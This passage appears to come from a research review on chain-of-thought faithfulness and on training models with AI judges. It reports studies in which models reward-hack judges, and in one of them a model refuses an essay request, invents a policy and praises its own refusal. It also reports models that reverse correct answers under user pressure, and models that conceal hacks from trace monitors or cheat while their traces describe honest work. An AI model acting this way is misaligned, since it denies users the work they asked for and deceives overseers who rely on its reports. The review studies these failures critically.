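A high score is meant to indicate a faithful trace, but the score can be misleading because a capable model can often repair the damage. If an evaluator deleted step 2 of the ticket response, the model could reread the price list and still choose ticket B, even if it had originally rejected A because it misread the price.

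### Adding a hint

In a hint test, the model answers a question with and without a hint, such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". The evaluator keeps the cases in which the answer changes to match the hint and checks the trace for an acknowledgement of the hint. Comparing the two answers gives the evaluator evidence about what caused the answer, which someone reading only the trace doesn't have.

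Scorers still have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. The method in *Lie to Me* (2026) first searches for set phrases. Three judges then read the unclear cases and decide whether the trace depends on the hint or merely mentions it. The paper validated this method only against another judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and used no human labels. Such comparisons can reveal large disagreements. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), an automated pipeline and a Claude Sonnet judge disagreed most about hints that expressed the user's opinion. The pipeline alone called the trace faithful in 883 cases, and Sonnet alone did so in 2.

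*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to testing faithfulness by whether a trace mentions a hint, because a model can repeat a hint and then reason independently, and a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. The paper's judge of whether traces mentioned the hint matched human labels only 80% of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports from earlier work that a trace may also omit the hint because the model had too little room to write everything down. A trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but the steps it contains may still have contributed to the answer.

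A hint can also make the reasoning redundant, whether or not the trace mentions it. When Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B for moral judgments, 58% of the traces contained at least one step with a clear effect on the answer, compared with 15% when the prompt included a hint.

### Does the answer depend on the prompt or the trace?

Jia and colleagues propose a more general test, published in May 2026, that does not need a hint. In faithful reasoning, information from the prompt should reach the answer through the trace. If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the trace leaves something out. They set three requirements:

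| Property | Question | Measures | Faithful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Does the trace settle the answer? | Another model's uncertainty (entropy) about the answer, given the trace | Low |
| Completeness | Does the trace include everything in the prompt that affects the answer? | Effect of blocking the prompt; prompt's share of the gradient | Low |
| Necessity | Does the model use the trace? | Effect of blocking the trace; trace's share of the gradient | High |

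One test prevents the model from attending directly to the prompt while it writes the answer, so that it sees only its reasoning trace. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*p*′), measures how much the answer probabilities change from *p* before blocking to *p*′ after, and is zero if they stay the same. Suppose a model gives an answer hinted at in the prompt a probability of 0.9, but only 0.3 when it sees just the trace. If there is one other possible answer, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.79. The trace evidently doesn't contain everything that made the model choose the hinted answer.

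The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. Adding up these sensitivities separately for the prompt and the trace gives each one's share of the total.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful, but the effect of blocking the trace ranked the models in the opposite order. This is modest support, because a measure would rank two models correctly half the time by chance. The comparison also relies on the disputed hint test. The blocking measure of completeness also becomes erratic when the model is almost certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues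 therefore rely mainly on the gradients, which an outside evaluator can't compute for a hosted model.

Jia and colleagues also used the idea to change training. In their most consistent method, only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to updates of the model's parameters. In one experiment, arithmetic problems came with a guess that was right 75% of the time. Models trained with this method mentioned the guess more often than models with ordinary training. To test whether the mention affected the answer, the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace. After ordinary training, the answer increasingly followed the guess in the prompt. With the new method, the guess in the trace had an effect at least comparable to that of the guess in the prompt.

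The method made shortcuts easier to see but did not generally prevent them. In a test using math problems with wrong hints, models followed the hints about equally often with either kind of training. With the new method, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly. The improvement may also be specific to these measures, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that training for one measure of faithfulness may not improve others.

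### Can people label faithfulness?

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) contains more than 1,000 traces that people labelled individually. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the traces in response to questions on logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two annotators labelled the traces independently, discussed doubtful cases, and then checked each other's labels until they agreed, discarding the cases they could not settle. The final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, but it doesn't show how often two people would agree on a first reading.

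The annotators called a trace unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen, or if its steps did not really connect the question to the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step, at about 24%. Under their instructions, a trace with errors could still be faithful, and they labelled 189 traces with wrong answers as faithful.

But the annotators saw only the question, the trace and the answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's real reasoning path, so they use visible signs instead. In one example, the annotators marked a trace about the origin of the word "coma" as unfaithful because it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. The model may have actually changed course at that point, which would make the trace incoherent but faithful. The annotators would probably also have accepted Llama's derivation of B, since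 nothing in it reveals the hint.

The labels can therefore establish that careful readers found a trace suspicious or incomplete, but not how the model reached its answer. This affects how to read the detector results. The table averages the published F1 scores for finding unfaithful traces over the four models and four sets of questions:

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Judge assessing the whole trace for faithfulness | 62 |
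| Judge checking each step for errors | 55 |
| Inserting mistakes | 45 |
| Answering early | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Random guessing | 32 |

The judges did best, but Shen and colleagues' published faithfulness prompt describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness that the annotators looked for. Agreement between the judges and the annotators shows that a judge can recognize the same signs in the same text. The intervention tests' low scores could come from faults in the tests, the labels or both.

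Angdembay and colleagues found that, among traces with correct answers, the step-removal score averaged 0.23 for those labelled faithful and 0.41 for those labelled unfaithful, although faithful traces should score higher. They suggest that a model that solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is removed, while one that only rationalized an answer cannot.

They also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge and measured its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives an unfaithful trace a higher suspicion score than a faithful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The judge scored 0.78 overall, 0.83 on traces with correct answers and 0.68 on traces with wrong ones. Scoring traces only by whether the answer was wrong would give 0.70, because annotators labelled 45% of traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers.

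A detector that uses a model's internal states may do better. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained one on FaithCoT-Bench and on a set of traces labelled by whether they admitted following a hint. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.74, compared with 0.54 for two small judges that read only the text. However, only the detector learned from labelled examples. The internal states came from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B as they read the traces, but other models had written most of those traces, so the states can't show directly what happened when those models produced their answers.

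### When the trace and the answer disagree

Some unfaithfulness is visible in the text because the trace reaches one conclusion and the response gives another. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (May 2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman produced such cases by pressuring models that had answered correctly. After the first answer, the user objected eight times without offering evidence, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong answer.

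In one case, Qwen3-32B was given a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the follow-up prompt "Are you sure?", its trace went through the options again and ended with "The answer is C", which was correct, but its response gave D.

For each question, Li and colleagues took the first reversal from a right answer to a wrong one and checked whether the trace still reached the right conclusion. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on 700 general-knowledge questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages:

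| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| First reversals | 67 | 179 |
| Reasoning still correct | 34 (50.7%) | 23 (12.8%) |
| Reasoning wrong or unclear | 33 | 156 |

On a harder set of questions, the shares were 50.0% and 14.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning channel causes the mismatch. The counts suggest a less alarming interpretation, because turning thinking on added only 11 mismatches and removed 123 reversals in which the reasoning failed too. With thinking off, the model has no separate trace that could contradict its response. Results for other models fit the pattern but rest on only 9 to 21 reversals each.

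These figures depend on correctly identifying the conclusion of each trace. Another copy of Qwen3-32B read up to 6,000 characters of each trace, without the question or the correct answer, and returned the letter that the reasoning concluded, or "N" if there was no clear conclusion. To check these results, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same text and prompt. On 100 mismatches, GPT-4o returned the same letter as Qwen 86 times, found no clear conclusion 13 times and returned a different letter once. This is good evidence that the conclusions Qwen returned were in the text. But if the character limit cut off a late change in the conclusion, both models would have missed it.

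Li and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatches by having the model answer again in line with its trace. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the cases in which it was used and worsened 56%. They attribute the failure to the traces, which under pressure contained both the right answer and the user's wrong suggestion.

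## What happens to the scores when models are trained on them?

Developers also use judges' scores to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes a response and receives a numerical reward for it, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded text more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from an answer key. Many requests have no answer key, so a judge's score can serve as the reward instead.

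### From a score to a reward

One common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to the same instruction, the judge scores them, and the program turns each score *r* into an *advantage*:

advantage = (*r* − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four responses to the ticket request score 3, 5, 5 and 7, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then makes every token of the last response more likely and every token of the first less likely. If the last response is the one with the false price, which the judge missed, the model becomes more likely to choose ticket B, but also to write that ticket A costs €68.

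Only differences between scores within the group affect training. A judge that scores every response one point too high therefore does no harm, despite its large signed bias. But the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same score. Probability-weighted scores make such ties less likely, which is a good reason to use them as rewards.

The greater danger is a rare error in a response's favor. Suppose one response in 100,000 is useless but has some feature that makes the judge give it top marks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured their judges' agreement on 738 examples. A test of that size would have less than a 1% chance of including such a response. A training run that samples a million responses would include about ten, and each would get a large advantage, so the model would write more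 of them. The agreement measured before training would then no longer apply, because the same judge would be scoring a different mix of responses.

### Training models against reasoning judges

A March 2026 study by Liu and colleagues tested how reliable judges' scores remain when models are trained on them. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. The *non-reasoning judges*, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, output a score directly. The *reasoning judges*, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

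Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training three other models. These models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning trace. The reference judge periodically scored their responses to 1,000 new instructions during training.

Most models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Using a larger judge only delayed it, and adding a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving far from its original output probabilities, did not prevent it.

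With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still led to reward hacking, though it was less severe than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

Agreement with the reference judge before training did not predict these results:

| Judge used for training | Krippendorff's alpha with the reference | High reference scores at the end? |
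|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 0.878 | no |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with a rubric for each instruction | 0.897 | no |
| Reasoning, 8B, without the reference's reasoning | 0.860 | no |
| Reasoning, 4B, with the reference's reasoning | 0.859 | yes |
| Reasoning, 8B, with the reference's reasoning | 0.893 | yes |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, so a developer choosing by agreement alone would have picked the wrong one. One of the two judges that succeeded had nearly the lowest agreement.

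### What the high-scoring responses were

"Succeeded" here means only that gpt-oss-120b gave high scores. When Liu and colleagues read responses from a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that the model had learned to refuse requests. One user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The model declined, invented a policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The reference judge treated the policy as real and gave the response a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them used this strategy.

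Because similar tricks had appeared in earlier experiments, the reference judge's prompt already included rules against them. Adding rules against this trick did not help.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, the Llama model scored 89.6%, just below o3's 92.4%. On the harder general prompts, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% and 86.2%. The second model's responses included made-up requirements and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's.

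Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning judges as more effective than the non-reasoning ones. This is true if the goal is a high score from gpt-oss-120b, but it is hard to see any benefit for a user who wanted an essay. A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b closely enough to share its weaknesses, so responses that got undeserved high scores from them also got them from gpt-oss-120b. Training against judges that had not learned from its reasoning led to tricks that gpt-oss-120b could detect.

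The apparent success is more dangerous than the failure because a developer who monitored training with gpt-oss-120b would have noticed the collapse under the non-reasoning judges but mistaken the refusals for steady improvement. Reading a handful of responses would have exposed the refusals. The study used no human ratings. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, so newer judges may resist this trick, but they could have other weaknesses that models learn to exploit during training.

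### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more favorable result. The researchers trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on *abductive reasoning*, or finding the explanation that best fits the evidence. In one of their test questions, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model has to decide whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny.

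The reward is the average of three scores:

reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

A program sets *correctness* to 1 or 0 based on the final answer. gpt-oss-120b reads the question and the reasoning trace and assigns the other two scores. *Coverage* is the share of the details in the question that the trace accounts for. *Direction* is 1 if the trace argues from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and argues back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. A correct answer whose trace covers two of three details and mixes directions gets (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.72.

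These scores can help when a reward for correctness alone gives the model nothing to learn from. Salimi and colleagues sampled four responses per question. If all four are correct, that reward gives each an advantage of zero, but coverage and direction can still distinguish careful traces from careless ones.

On eleven kinds of task not used in training, every model trained with process rewards did better than both its original version and a version trained on correctness alone. The average gain was 7.4 points over the original and 2.7 over correctness alone, so most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest gain was 30.8 points, for a DeepSeek model on murder mysteries, but training on correctness alone produced 30.0 of those points. The extra 2.7 points are still good evidence for the process rewards, because programs checked the final answers against known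 ones, and a model could not have gained those points just by writing reasoning that a judge rates highly.

The evidence about the traces is weaker. These are averages for the DeepSeek model over ten of the test sets:

| | Original | Correctness only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Direction (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Ruling out alternatives | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
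| Changing course after an error | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

Training rewarded only the first two qualities, so the rise in the other three suggests a broader change in how the model reasons. But a language model scored all five, and Salimi and colleagues warn that the evaluation may be circular because the rewards relied on the same kind of judgment. Using a different judge for the final scores would reduce the problem, but two judges can make the same mistake. Salimi and colleagues recommend human evaluation.

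Neither process reward checks whether a step is true. The version trained on correctness alone produced a trace in which Brad walked away happy because he had seen a shooting star reflected in the fountain. The reasoning in that trace starts from the evidence and mentions both the fountain and the whistling, so a judge could reasonably give it high marks for coverage and direction. Equal weights add another risk, because a wrong answer with a perfect trace earns 0.67, twice as much as a right answer whose trace scores zero on both process rewards.

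### When training penalizes what the model admits

A reward can also change what a model writes about its behavior without improving the behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's announcement of its safety work on that model, describes a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

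During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were roughly 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the traces would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the traces would still have caught most of the hacks, but would have seen a slight decrease while the total rose by about a quarter.

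In a comparable run without the penalty on the traces, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing hacking, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which may have had other causes.

### Should training score the trace at all?

The case against training on these scores starts with the value of traces as evidence of what a model is doing. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* includes a trace in which an agent asked to repair code revealed that it was reward hacking. Until then, the only general way to catch such behavior was for people to look for it by hand, which becomes impractical as agents do more. Reading traces automatically is a promising alternative, but only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing. A model penalized for admitting a shortcut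 can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by leaving out the admission, and the second is often easier. Google cites a case of its own to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

However, leaving the trace unscored doesn't guarantee that it will be honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to cheat while their traces described a real attempt at the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, perhaps because a trace about honest work is closer to what the original model would have written. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding only results can also encourage motivated reasoning.

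Chen and colleagues argue for scoring the trace in their survey of rubrics, because rewards for results reinforce bad reasoning whenever it happens to end in the right answer. With the ticket response, a process reward model or a judge that checks each step could penalize the false price without penalizing the choice. Training on correct outcomes can even teach a model to cheat, as it did in *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. A stated intention to pass the tests appeared in 32% of the reasoning traces, and checking only the results would not have revealed it.

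The two sides are partly talking about different rewards. Salimi and colleagues rewarded traces for using the evidence, and the better answers on new tasks suggest that the extra reasoning helped. Google's run penalized a model for disclosing something, and the model could avoid the penalty by not disclosing it. But a reward for good reasoning can also encourage text that merely looks like good reasoning, and higher accuracy doesn't show that the trace is still a reliable record of what the model did. The case against scoring the trace seems stronger where developers depend on it to catch misconduct.

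Developers could base the reward only on the explanation in the response, not on the reasoning trace. If the model guessed that a ticket costs €68, it would then lose reward for telling the user that price as fact, but not for writing in its trace that it had guessed. Training on the explanation may still change the trace, because the same parameters produce both texts and a habit learned in one can spread to the other.
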